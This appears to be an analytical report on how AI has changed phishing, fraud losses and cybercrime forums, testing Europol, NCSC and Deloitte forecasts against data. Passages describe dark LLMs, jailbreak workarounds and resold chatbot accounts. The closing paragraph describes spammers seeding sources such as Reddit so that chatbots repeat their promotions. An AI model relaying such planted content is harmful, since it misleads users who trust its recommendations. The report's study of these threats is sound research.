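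Matching an expert makes expert-quality phishing cheaper, but no more persuasive than the best messages criminals could already send. When Heiding and colleagues researched and wrote to four targets by hand, they needed about 34 minutes for each, whereas the automated process cost about four cents. If a skilled fraudster's time is worth $20 an hour, the manual email costs about $11. At a click rate of 54 per cent for both, each click costs $21 by hand and seven cents with AI. In the earlier formula, *p* stays the same and *N* can grow. The researchers calculate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences, but this figure comes from an economic model, and they had no financial records from criminals to check it against.

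Czybik and colleagues made a fairer comparison between human and AI emails. A senior researcher, using the same kind of public information as the models, had five minutes to read about each of 100 targets and two minutes to write each email. The researcher's emails had more than twice the click rate of the AI's. The AI could still be the better investment, because its emails cost three cents each, or about 30 cents per click, while the researcher's would cost about $2.30 each at $20 an hour, or nearly $10 per click.

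The researchers' headline finding, that AI tailoring almost tripled the click rate, needs correcting because all the tailored emails went to people they could find online, while most of the generic emails went to people they could not. The better comparison is the roughly 600 people with a public profile who received a generic email. Of these, 5.6 to 7.6 per cent clicked when AI wrote the email and 3.3 to 6.1 per cent when a person did, depending on how much information was available about the recipient. Compared with this group, tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2, but this estimate is uncertain because each subgroup had only about 100 people.

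More personal information did not make the AI's emails more effective. About 12 per cent of people with short or medium-length profiles clicked on the tailored email, compared with 6.3 per cent of those with the longest profiles. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose details, which made the emails vaguer. People with long profiles may also be warier, since they clicked slightly less on generic emails too, though that difference was not statistically significant.

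Czybik and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit, because they used weak models and the university had warned its staff to expect simulated phishing. Stronger models would probably do better, as Heiding and colleagues' results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest. On the other hand, the university exempted the emails from its spam filter. This mattered little, since the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. But if a criminal reused the same sender names or web addresses, defenders could block those.

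Clicks also overstate success, because people can click without losing anything. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), researchers imitated attacks from inside a large organisation and recorded what people did after clicking. Of 684 people who received an AI-written email, 87 clicked the link and 35 entered data on the page it opened, about the same as with human-written emails. A thief who gets a password this way may still fail if the account asks for a second proof of identity, or may get in and find nothing worth stealing. None of these trials followed a real criminal campaign to the point where victims lost money.

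### Did the total amount of phishing rise?

Phishing and spoofing complaints to the FBI, which runs the main American complaint centre for internet crime, fell by 36 per cent between 2023 and 2025, the same two years in which AI came to write most spam. Complaints had risen from about 115,000 in 2019 to 298,878 in 2023. They then dropped to 193,407 in 2024, according to SOCRadar, a security company that compared the annual reports. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 191,561 for 2025. One might expect complaints to have risen if AI had made phishing much cheaper and more effective.

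This is evidence against a visible surge in phishing in the United States, but it doesn't show that criminals sent less of it. People complain only about messages that reach them, that they recognise as fraudulent and that they think are worth reporting. Complaints could fall because filters improved or because fakes became so convincing that some victims never realised they had been deceived. The FBI also has separate categories for business email compromise and for fake officials and support staff, so a phishing email that led to a larger fraud may be counted in another category.

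Other counts moved in the opposite direction. Fraud.org, an American consumer site, recorded an 85 per cent rise in phishing and spoofing reports in 2025, according to *New Report*, its list of the year's top scams. That count could have risen because more people had heard of the site, and it covers only one year. The FBI's series is longer and probably a better guide, but the disagreement is a good reason not to treat either as a measure of how many phishing emails criminals sent.

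Security companies have published far more dramatic numbers. In October 2023 the email-security company SlashNext reported a 1,265 per cent increase in malicious phishing emails, to nearly 14 times as many, and news headlines linked the rise to ChatGPT. *Send to which account?* (2025), a paper on software that baits scammers, still listed the number in its references two years later. But SlashNext counted malicious emails whether or not AI wrote them, so the number doesn't measure AI use, and the link to ChatGPT rests on timing.

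The timing of the increase is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it. A company's count of malicious emails depends on how many customers it has, what its software can detect and which starting month it chooses. The Barracuda data also make ChatGPT hard to believe as the cause, because the AI share of spam was still rising gradually in 2023 and jumped only in March 2024. If ChatGPT had caused a 14-fold increase, AI-written messages should already have made up most malicious email by the time SlashNext published. Complaints to the FBI also less than tripled in the four years to 2023.

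### How the Europol and NCSC predictions fared

Europol was partly right to predict that criminals could produce phishing faster, more authentically and on a much larger scale. Criminals do use LLMs to write in bulk, and the text has fewer mistakes. But the FBI's counts don't show the larger scale, and the vendor figure that seems to show it doesn't isolate AI's contribution. Europol set no deadline, but two years after its warning more than half of spam was AI-written, so it was right about the speed of adoption for the crudest kind of email.

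The NCSC observed that generative AI could already produce convincing messages without the language mistakes that often give phishing away, and thought it highly likely that this would increase over the two years to January 2026, which it did. The NCSC was also almost certain that AI would make social engineering more effective, more efficient and harder to detect. This second forecast was partly borne out. The gain in efficiency is well established. Tailored AI emails have beaten generic ones in experiments, but nobody has measured the gain in effectiveness among real victims, and in April 2025 people were still writing most of the targeted payment fraud emails that Barracuda caught.

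The predicted "significant uplift" for novices is harder to judge. In all three trials in the table, people who knew a lot about phishing designed the emails or the software that wrote them. Czybik and colleagues think criminals could copy their method with moderate effort, which suggests the uplift is available. Showing that novices have obtained it would require a trial in which novices run the whole campaign, with and without a chatbot.

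The boldest prediction was that by 2025 everyone, even people who knew a lot about security, would find it difficult to tell whether an email was genuine. The most direct support comes from *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), in which participants rated how suspicious emails seemed. On average, people who saw real spear-phishing emails rated them 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless emails, while people who saw AI-written ones based on the target's social media posts rated them 0.36 points *less* suspicious than harmless emails.

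But the people who gave these ratings saw only the email, and recipients can check other things. In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, participants who distrusted an email most often mentioned the sender, whose address the researchers had to fake. Software can also help. When the same team asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether emails were suspicious, it flagged 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones, although with so small a sample of legitimate emails, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 15 per cent. None of these experiments compared security experts with other people, which would be necessary to test a claim about "everyone". The claim was partly correct, because a well-tailored fake can fool many ordinary readers, as skilled human fraudsters had already shown, but the evidence does not extend to experts or to every email.

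## Did AI drive up fraud losses?

The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its report for 2025. Of the 1,008,597 complaints it recorded, 22,364 (2.2 per cent) referred to AI. Those complaints accounted for $893 million (4.3 per cent) of the $20.877 billion in total losses. The share varied a good deal between types of fraud, as the FBI's figures for six of them show.

| Type of fraud | All losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
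|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonation of government | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
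| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

These shares are best treated as a minimum estimate of how often fraudsters used AI, because a complaint counts as AI-related only if it mentions AI, and many victims can't tell when it was used. In business email compromise, for example, the Barracuda study found that AI was writing at least 14 per cent of messages by April 2025, but only 135 of the 24,768 complaints, or 0.5 per cent, mentioned AI.

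The FBI's total for AI-related losses isn't a fully reliable minimum, because any reference to AI is enough to meet the FBI's definition. The total could include money lost to a fake "AI trading" program whose sellers used no AI. This is most likely to matter in investment fraud, which accounts for about 70 per cent of the AI-related losses.

The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is surely true of some victims, but the FBI's data are not enough to conclude that it is true of many, because the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters had not used AI.

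The $893 million also doesn't measure how much AI added to fraud losses, because it includes money that victims would have lost anyway. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write weeks of friendly messages and the victim sends $50,000 to a fake trading site. The FBI counts the whole $50,000 as AI-related, even if the fraudster would have obtained the same sum by typing the messages himself. But the total leaves out losses in which AI made the difference and nobody noticed it was used. We don't know which error is larger.

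Average losses are rough evidence, but they suggest that AI does not generally make each victim lose much more. In investment fraud, complaints that mentioned AI had higher average losses than the rest, at about $145,000 against $117,000. In romance fraud they had lower average losses, at about $30,000 against $40,000, and the pattern was similar for fake technical support. AI could still help fraudsters reach more victims, which average losses would not show.

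### Why a survey found more AI than the FBI did

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) reports a much higher share. Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026, and 472 of them said that they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025. Of those 472, 12 per cent said the scam involved AI or a deepfake. The margin of error is 5.2 percentage points, so the true share of people who would give that answer is probably between 7 and 17 per cent, and chance alone does not explain the difference from the FBI's 2.2 per cent.

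Much of the difference probably arises because Gallup asked every victim whether AI was involved, while the FBI relies on people to mention it. Gallup also counted only cases in which someone was deceived out of money, whereas the FBI's million complaints include data breaches, harassment and phishing messages that cost the recipient nothing.

People who complain to the government are also unrepresentative of scam victims. Victims reported only 13 per cent of the scams in the survey to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, or to federal law enforcement. They reported 3 per cent of scams that cost less than $125 and 20 per cent of those that cost $2,000 or more. If AI is common in small scams, such as fake online shops, federal records will miss most of that use.

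Gallup's respondents had to judge for themselves whether a scam involved AI, which Gallup acknowledges is difficult. The 12 per cent is also a share of scams, not of money lost. It shows how common AI seems to victims better than the FBI's count does, but it is no better at showing how many of them would have kept their money if the scammers hadn't used AI.

Scaling up the official figures does not solve the problem either. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America put the "true" cost of online scams and crimes in 2025, including unreported cases, at $148.2 billion, and the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share is still 4.3 per cent. The method appears to assume that victims of AI fraud are as likely to complain as other victims, which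 is one of the things we would want to find out. Gallup's own estimate of total losses was $68 billion, but the range was wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion, because a few very large losses strongly affect the average.

### Losses before and after ChatGPT

If AI were the main cause of rising fraud losses, one would expect losses to rise faster once criminals had chatbots. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so nearly all of that year's losses came before it.

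| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Fraud losses show no sharp break after ChatGPT's release, in either percentage or dollar growth. They grew by about 57 per cent a year in the two years before the release and by about 27 per cent a year in the three years after it. The average yearly increase in dollars rose slightly, from roughly $3 billion to roughly $3.5 billion.

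The FTC's figures follow a similar pattern. The News International's *Cost of AI deepfake scams to soar to $10.5 trillion by 2025* reports that losses reported to the FTC rose by 44 per cent in 2022, to nearly $8.8 billion. Fortune reports a further rise of 14 per cent in 2023, to more than $10 billion. Reported losses then rose to $12.8 billion in 2024, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people, and to $16 billion in 2025. These figures aren't fully independent confirmation, because the FTC's database includes reports from other federal agencies.

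*Under attack* (Durrett, 2025) reports that an FBI spokesperson blamed AI for the surge in losses since 2020. The spokesperson's quoted words are more careful, mentioning both a shift towards attacking online services such as online banking and fraudsters "incorporating AI tools". The increase was already under way two years before the public had chatbots, so chatbots can't have started it. They may have sustained growth that would otherwise have faded as the pandemic's rush to online services ended, but there is no way to observe what would have happened without them.

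Cryptocurrency is the most obvious other cause, since it lets thieves move money across borders quickly and makes stolen money hard to recover. Losses involving cryptocurrency came to $11.4 billion in 2025, more than half of the FBI's total. They had grown by 22 per cent in a year, which accounts for about half of the overall increase. Losses without cryptocurrency grew slightly faster, so cryptocurrency doesn't fully explain the increase. About three quarters of AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency. The same gang may use a chatbot to win a victim's trust and cryptocurrency to take the money.

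Business email compromise is a cleaner test, because it depends heavily on a convincing message and the victim is usually a business that can see its money has gone. The FBI received 21,832 complaints about it in 2022, with losses of about $2.7 billion, and 24,768 in 2025, with losses of $3.0 billion. Both numbers rose by about 13 per cent, while total losses doubled. Better writing should have helped criminals most with this kind of fraud, but there is little sign of a surge, though defences may also have improved.

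British figures also suggest that better tools for fraudsters need not produce higher losses. British fraudsters had access to the same chatbots as everyone else, but British losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which the fraudster persuades the victim to make a bank transfer, fell by 2 per cent in 2024, to just over £450 million. The number of cases fell by 20 per cent. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026), which reports these figures, credits the banks' investment in systems that interrupt suspicious payments.

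Some of the American increase may also reflect changes in reporting. Phishing complaints from people who gave their age as 60 or over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while phishing complaints as a whole fell by more than a third. Criminals probably did not change their targets that abruptly. It is more likely that different people complained or that more of them stated their age.

### Deloitte's $40 billion

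The best-known forecast of the financial damage came from Deloitte, which predicted in May 2024 that generative AI could help raise annual American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. Its analysts scored each of the 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks on how much generative AI might help fraudsters, then assumed growth rates for each type under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios of AI adoption.

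The forecast's $12.3 billion starting point covered all fraud, not only AI fraud. The method implies this, and Satish Lalchand, who co-wrote the forecast, confirmed it a year later when he told Durrett's publication that fraud losses in the United States had been $12.5 billion in 2023. That is also the FBI's total for every kind of internet crime that year. If AI fraud alone had cost $12.3 billion, it would have accounted for nearly all the money Americans reported losing online in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year.

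Many people read the forecast that way anyway. Auto Finance News wrote of "losses tied to gen AI" rising from $12.3 billion to $40 billion. The Daily Hodl (2024), a cryptocurrency news site, described the $12.3 billion as fraud from generative AI. Deloitte eventually made the same mistake. *Trust under Pressure* (Kaiser and Steinorth, 2026), a presentation by its German firm, labelled a chart of the forecast "U.S. GenAI-enabled fraud losses", with $12 billion for 2023 and $21 billion for 2025. The FBI's count of AI-related losses for 2025 was about 4 per cent of that $21 billion, and even the Consumer Federation's scaled-up estimate was less than a third of it.

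The original wording was easy to misread, because "gen AI could enable fraud losses to reach" can refer to either the whole $40 billion or only the last part of the rise. The News International made a similar but larger mistake when its headline presented a forecast of $10.5 trillion for all cybercrime as the cost of "AI deepfake scams".

The $40 billion figure was also the highest of three scenarios. The Daily Hodl reported a base case of $30 billion, and Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported a conservative case of about $22 billion. Few people who repeated the forecast mentioned the lower figures.

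As a prediction about all fraud, the forecast has done well so far. The German presentation shows forecast losses of $16 billion in 2024 and $21 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $16.6 billion and $20.9 billion. Losses would still have to grow 38 per cent a year for two years to reach $40 billion in 2027. If they keep growing at the 2025 rate, they will reach about $33 billion that year, between the base and aggressive scenarios.

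This success is weak evidence about AI, because losses had already grown by an average of 35 per cent a year from 2021 to 2023. Extending that trend would have given about $23 billion for 2025 without any assumptions about AI. Deloitte's more specific forecast for email fraud is more informative about AI's role. Deloitte estimated that losses from email fraud using generative AI could reach $11.5 billion by 2027 in its aggressive scenario. Losses from all business email compromise, with or without AI, would have to nearly quadruple in two years to reach that figure.

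Deloitte later published a narrower forecast for authorised push payment fraud in the United States. In its main scenario, losses grow by about 16 per cent a year, from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028. That is half the growth rate in the earlier forecast, which covered a different set of crimes. If AI-driven fraud outpaces defences, Deloitte expects losses to reach $18.2 billion in 2028.

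### What AI does inside a scam

The largest losses come from fake cryptocurrency investments, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI attributes these scams largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to carry them out. A worker contacts the victim by text message, social media or a dating app, and moves the conversation to a private messaging service. The victim joins what looks like an investment group, sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform and sees invented profits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the gang demands "taxes" and fees, and disappears.

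Language models help scammers mainly with the conversation. They can translate, supply scripts and, according to the FBI, quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that this removed a limit on growth. A trained person used to have to keep up each conversation for weeks in the victim's language, which restricted how many people a gang could target at once.

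This account of the bottleneck is plausible but probably incomplete. Forced labour is already cheap, so a compound would save less on wages by using a model than a legitimate call centre would. A model may help more with workers' language skills, which are harder to replace. The gang still needs a believable trading site and a way to launder the proceeds. Europol covered much of this in 2023 when it warned about fraudsters with poor English, although it discussed individual fraudsters more than an industry with forced labour.

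Voice cloning is a different technology from a language model, though a fraudster can use both. In one version of the "grandparent scam", the caller imitates a relative who urgently needs money. Americans reported losing a little over $5 million to such distress scams in 2025, or about 0.02 per cent of all losses to internet crime. Even if many victims never reported their losses, this is a small sum for a crime that so many warnings mention. The British government was right in 2023 to expect more voice cloning, but criminals had already used it. Jagtiani and colleagues describe a theft, reported in October 2021, in which fraudsters used a cloned voice to persuade a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates to transfer $35 million.

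The most famous deepfake fraud took place in Hong Kong in January 2024. An employee of Arup, an engineering firm, received a message, seemingly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. The employee was suspicious and asked for a video call. The officer and several colleagues on the call looked and sounded as expected, but all of them were fakes. The employee then made 15 transfers worth $25.6 million, according to Kaiser and Steinorth. Jagtiani and colleagues give the loss as $3.2 million, apparently because they mistook 25 million US dollars for Hong Kong dollars.

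The Arup case showed that a deepfake could defeat a check that many firms trusted, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. Businesses reported $30 million in AI-related losses from business email compromise in 2025, only slightly more than Arup lost in a day. The British government's forecast of more sophisticated impersonation fits the case well, though it did not describe a meeting with several fake colleagues.

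The early forecasts paid much less attention to fake job applicants. North Korea has reportedly sent thousands of people abroad to deceive companies into hiring them as remote IT workers, and uses the income to fund its weapons programme. The FBI identified dozens of companies that had hired these workers, and found that some of the workers also stole data. It separately describes online interviews in which the applicant's voice appears to be altered or cloned. The applicant's lips do not quite match the words, or a cough is heard without the matching movement.

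The FBI does not state how many of those applicants were North Korean. The $13 million in AI-related employment losses does not measure the scheme either, because the FBI's employment category mainly concerns people who lose money to fake jobs. An applicant who wants access to a company's network may cause no immediate loss. Europol and the British government had foreseen better impersonation in general, but they were mainly concerned about criminals deceiving customers or staff rather than getting hired themselves.

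### Do gangs that use AI earn more?

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has published the most striking evidence of uplift. It estimated that scammers took a record $17 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 (Garcia 2026, *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing*). Scam operations with links to sellers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for those without such links (Infosecurity Magazine, *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*).

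According to Investment Executive, Chainalysis started with known scammers and looked for their payments to AI vendors on the blockchain, the public record of cryptocurrency transactions. This method has an advantage over surveys and complaints because it doesn't depend on victims noticing AI and it records money that actually moved. But it compares gangs that chose to buy AI tools with gangs that did not, and the two groups probably already differed before the purchases. For example, a large gang has more money to spend on software and more staff to use it.

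An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI has no effect, and that every large gang takes $5 million and every small one $500,000. If 60 per cent of the gangs that buy AI tools are large, their average is

0.60 × $5 million + 0.40 × $0.5 million = $3.2 million

If only about 5 per cent of the other gangs are large, the average for all the other gangs is roughly $720,000. This reproduces Chainalysis's result almost exactly, even though AI adds nothing to any gang's earnings in this example. The true effect is unlikely to be zero, but the comparison cannot distinguish a large effect from none.

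The classification could also understate a real effect. A gang that uses a free chatbot, or pays for one with a stolen card, makes no blockchain payment to an AI vendor, so it is counted in the group without AI links. If chatbots help such gangs, that group's average rises and the gap between the groups narrows.

Operations with AI links received 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89 for the others. The Next Web takes this to mean that AI lets the same operation reach and persuade more people. However, the operations with AI links took in only 4.5 times as much money from nine times as many transfers, so their average transfer was about half as large if both kinds of operation ran for equally long. This pattern fits AI increasing the number of payments better than it fits AI making each victim pay more, but it would also fit if the gangs with AI links had more staff.

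The 4.5-fold difference is good evidence that successful gangs buy AI tools, but only weak evidence that the tools made them successful. A better test would track gangs' earnings before and after they first paid for AI tools, and compare them with those of gangs that had been earning similar amounts but bought none. Chainalysis's records of past payments might make this possible.

### How the fraud forecasts fared

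Europol was partly right in predicting that online fraud would become faster, more convincing and larger in scale. Fraudsters adopted AI for the tasks Europol described, and American fraud losses have doubled since 2022. But losses were already growing quickly, and business email compromise, a type of fraud Europol named, has grown little.

The British government's forecast that scams, impersonation and voice cloning would become more frequent and more sophisticated was also partly correct. The Arup theft and the disguised job interviews are evidence of greater sophistication. It is harder to show that these crimes became more frequent, especially in Britain, where cases of authorised push payment fraud fell in 2024.

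Deloitte's forecast is for 2027, so it can't be fully judged yet. Total losses followed its highest scenario through 2025, but email fraud losses look likely to fall far short of its figure. Present records can't show whether generative AI "enabled" the increase, because nobody, including the FBI, has measured how much victims would have lost without it. The popular claim that AI fraud alone cost Americans $12.3 billion in 2023 is not what Deloitte predicted, and the FBI's figures don't support it.

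## Did chatbots turn novices into cybercriminals?

Europol ended its March 2023 warning by predicting that dark LLMs might become a key criminal business and that it would become easier than ever to commit crimes with "no necessary prior knowledge" (quoted in Tech Wire Asia's *Europol*). The British government had made a similar forecast about less skilled attackers.

The two parts don't depend on each other. Beginners could learn from ordinary chatbots even if nobody sold criminal ones, and sellers could profit from customers who never manage to commit a crime. Cybercrime forums are a good place to test both parts because beginners publicly ask for help there and sellers have to advertise.

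### WormGPT and its imitators

The best-known dark LLM, WormGPT, went on sale in July 2023 for about €109 a month. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such products using 2023 data, counted 212 criminal AI services, but only 14 were for sale. The other 198 were projects set up on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites for building chatbots. A project counted as criminal if it produced usable malicious code, a phishing email or a fake website when the researchers asked for one.

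Lin and colleagues also traced $28,325 in payments over about eight weeks to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT's seller used. At that pace, WormGPT would have earned about $190,000 in a year. By comparison, Chainalysis estimated that the average scam operation without links to AI sellers took $719,000 in cryptocurrency in 2025. WormGPT's seller announced its closure before it had run for a year and blamed press attention.

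Some buyers received nothing, including the researchers, who paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT and never got access to any of them. They obtained nine other services and tested them on several tasks. The two best at programming produced code that compiled about two thirds of the time, and antivirus scanners missed nearly all of it. But when the researchers asked for attacks on two publicly known software flaws, none of the 22 programs that compiled worked, and eight of them only printed a description of the flaw.

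The phishing emails were no better. In one test, 83 participants recognised 78 per cent of the services' emails as phishing, compared with 69 per cent of phishing emails written before these models existed. The participants saw no sender addresses, so the test compares only the text. All these results concern models from 2023. They show the quality of what early customers bought, but are little guide to what a criminal could do with a 2026 model.

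Most sellers had not built their own model. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, three of the nine services stopped working. In a forum post quoted by Hughes and colleagues, people who said they had developed a much-reported dark LLM admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get the same or better results without it.

Hughes and colleagues found that sellers advertised new dark LLMs on most of the major forums until late 2024, but that discussion of them had been declining since early that year. WormGPT, the most famous, featured in fewer than 25 threads at any one time. Forum members mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, and complained that the tools could not write usable code without expert help. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners using the tools successfully.

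*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 163 conversations on 21 forums between January and July 2025. Forum members named 27 criminal AI products but mentioned only six of them more than twice. Experienced members dismissed several as scams or as ordinary chatbots with the safeguards removed.

By 2026 WormGPT had become a brand name that anyone could use. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that current versions share no code with the original and often just pass their customers' requests to a commercial model such as Grok. Although Rapid7 sells security services and could benefit from exaggerating the threat, it calls many of the smaller brands "scam-of-the-month" services.

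Criminals can also get AI by buying stolen accounts for mainstream chatbots. Rapid7 considers this trade underappreciated, and Hughes and colleagues also found an active market in resold accounts. Buyers get cheated here too. Since January 2026, notably more sellers on the forums have been taking money for access to Anthropic's Claude that they do not have.

Europol's prediction about dark LLMs was hedged and undated, so it can't be tested if read strictly. But by mid-2026 they had not become a "key" business model in any ordinary sense of the word. The products exist, but forum members showed little sustained interest in them, and the one seller whose income researchers have traced earned little.

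The NCSC's prediction that capable groups would almost certainly sell AI-enabled tools was more accurate, and it partly came true. *AI in the underground*, by Sophos, another security company, describes a seller who in April 2026 advertised an updated version of Cobalt Strike with a connection to Claude. Cobalt Strike is a program for testing network security that intruders also use. Sophos had not checked whether this or the other tools it found did what their sellers claimed.

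### How much did forum users talk about AI?

Many of the 97,895 threads that Hughes and colleagues collected mention AI only in passing, because their search included a whole thread if a single post contained a word such as "AI", "prompt" or "model". The researchers then used software to group the threads into 122 topics. Eleven of these concerned AI, and they never had more than 100 threads a month between November 2022 and December 2025.

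This figure is too low, because the software could not assign every thread to a topic. The researchers found that it left out 43.7 per cent of threads on six boards devoted to AI. If it missed the same share everywhere, the true peak could have been as high as 100/(1 − 0.437), or about 178 threads a month. That is still a small part of the roughly 2,600 threads a month that matched the search words.

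Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied Dread, a large English-language forum reachable only through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. They collected 373,024 posts and comments from nine sections on fraud, covering February 2018 to January 2026. Of these, 1,102 (about 0.3 per cent) mentioned AI.

Mentions of AI on the forum rose from an average of 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month afterwards. The second figure is slightly too high because the researchers divided by 35 months, although their data cover 38 months after the release. Dividing by 38 gives about 27 per month, still a 19-fold increase. Some of the increase may reflect growth in the forum, since the researchers counted mentions per month rather than per post.

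The mentions were very unevenly distributed. If every section had discussed AI at the forum-wide rate, the number of mentions in each would be

expected mentions = posts and comments in the section × 1,102 / 373,024

The table compares this number with the actual count for three of the sections.

| Section of Dread | Posts and comments | Expected AI mentions | Actual AI mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
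| Hacking | 65,332 | 193 | 682 |
| Bank fraud | 6,467 | 19 | 3 |
| Money laundering | 11,231 | 33 | 5 |

The hacking section raises the forum-wide rate considerably, so excluding it gives a fairer comparison. The rate across the other eight sections is about 0.14 per cent. At that rate, the bank-fraud section would have nine mentions of AI and the laundering section 15, but the actual counts are about a third of that. The first mentions also came late, in May 2024 for bank fraud and February 2025 for laundering.

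However, these counts measure how often people mentioned AI, not how many used it. They would include a member who made fun of ChatGPT but omit a fraudster who wrote every message with it and never mentioned it. Sundriyal and colleagues also suggest that members of the bank-fraud section do much of their business elsewhere, for example in private messages. The low counts therefore show only that AI was not a common subject of public advice on bank fraud or laundering.

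A decline in discussion is also hard to interpret. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, threads about writing web articles with AI peaked early, then steadily declined. The researchers think members stopped asking how to do it once they had methods that worked. Discussion of dark LLMs declined too, but the researchers had found very few reports of anyone using them successfully. They could tell the two cases apart only by reading the threads.

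### Why beginners preferred ready-made scripts

Long before ChatGPT, most kinds of cybercrime had stopped requiring programming skill. People who predicted that AI would lower the skill barrier assumed that this requirement was still keeping novices out. Hughes and colleagues explain that since the 2000s criminals have increasingly sold services to each other, so a customer no longer needs to understand the tools. For example, someone who wants to knock a website offline can pay a "booter", a service that floods the site with traffic. Forum members also sell ready-made scripts, and give them away once they become less effective.

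A chatbot has to compete with ready-made scripts that already work. Other people have tested them, and the seller may help to set them up. A beginner who asks a chatbot for a program has to describe it correctly, run it, notice any faults and explain them to the chatbot. One forum member pointed out that people who don't understand code won't know which part has broken, and will struggle even to ask for a repair.

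Experienced programmers can divide a job into small steps and check each answer. Hughes and colleagues found that these programmers used chatbots mainly instead of searching for error messages, copying code from websites and consulting reference sheets. One member had spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Members who praised chatbots in this way were mostly talking about legal jobs and hobbies, and programmers had to spend some of the time they saved checking the code.

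Members often ridiculed others who posted their own attempts at AI-assisted malware. After one described using a chatbot to hide a malicious program from antivirus software, another replied that if this was the future of malware, security analysts would need to work only an hour a day. Up to the end of 2025, the researchers found no credible account of anyone using an LLM to discover a new software flaw, and no serious malware for sale with a built-in LLM.

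Safety limits on the mainstream chatbots also hindered beginners. By late 2024, members were complaining that workarounds were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Open-weight models avoid this problem because their makers can't change copies that have already been downloaded, but members found them slower and less capable, and they need expensive hardware. This is evidence that imperfect safeguards can still reduce misuse, because beginners may give up more easily than determined experts.

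Another reason chatbots did not replace the forums as a place to learn hacking is social. Many newcomers want company and a reputation as much as technical knowledge, and Hughes and colleagues found that they had little interest in talking to an AI instead. Several forums tried to attract members with their own chatbots, and some users complained that they had come to talk to people.

Hughes and colleagues found a change when they extended their study to July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, 575 of which they read closely. Forum members had begun to adopt AI coding assistants, especially Claude, on a large scale in January, at about the same time as legitimate software companies. Members mostly used the assistants for the ordinary programming that any online business needs, such as building websites, and less often for code specific to crime.

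Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of the assistants. Skilled members could, but many announced that they had finished a project with AI and then complained that they could not make money from it. Others reported falling prices for software work, and in a typical discussion of personal finances, some members were supplementing their income from fraud with low-paid manual jobs. Hughes and colleagues call the improvement a "new baseline". When everyone can write code faster, no seller gains an advantage by doing so, and buyers may pay less.

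These later findings make some earlier summaries of the study out of date. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, which announced the results before a conference in June 2026, reported that criminals had been "struggling to adopt AI". That fairly described the data up to 2025. By mid-2026 adoption was widespread, but it had not helped beginners or brought in extra income.

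### Search-engine spam, bots and romance scams

AI spread fastest in schemes that earn very little per attempt and so need a huge number of attempts. The clearest example is search-engine spam, in which people mass-produce web pages, try to get them ranked high in Google's results and collect money from advertisers. One forum member described generating hundreds of pages by copying a list of local doctors from an online directory and having an LLM turn each entry into sentences.

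AI also made this business harder. From 2024 onwards, spammers complained that their income was falling because people were asking chatbots or reading the AI summaries above Google's results instead of visiting their sites. Many responded by using LLMs to produce even more pages, which may further reduce the income from each page. Others sold AI-written e-books, often earning only a few hundred dollars a week. Both schemes still needed people to edit the text and manage the sites.

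Some members of spammers' forums have started trying to influence what chatbots recommend. They post about a product on sites that AI companies use as sources, such as Reddit, hoping that a chatbot will repeat what they wrote. One member reported that he owned more than 30 per cent of the sources a chatbot cited on his subject, but that this had not yet brought him any visitors. This could become a serious problem if more people rely on chatbots for advice, because members of these forums have years of experience running fake accounts.

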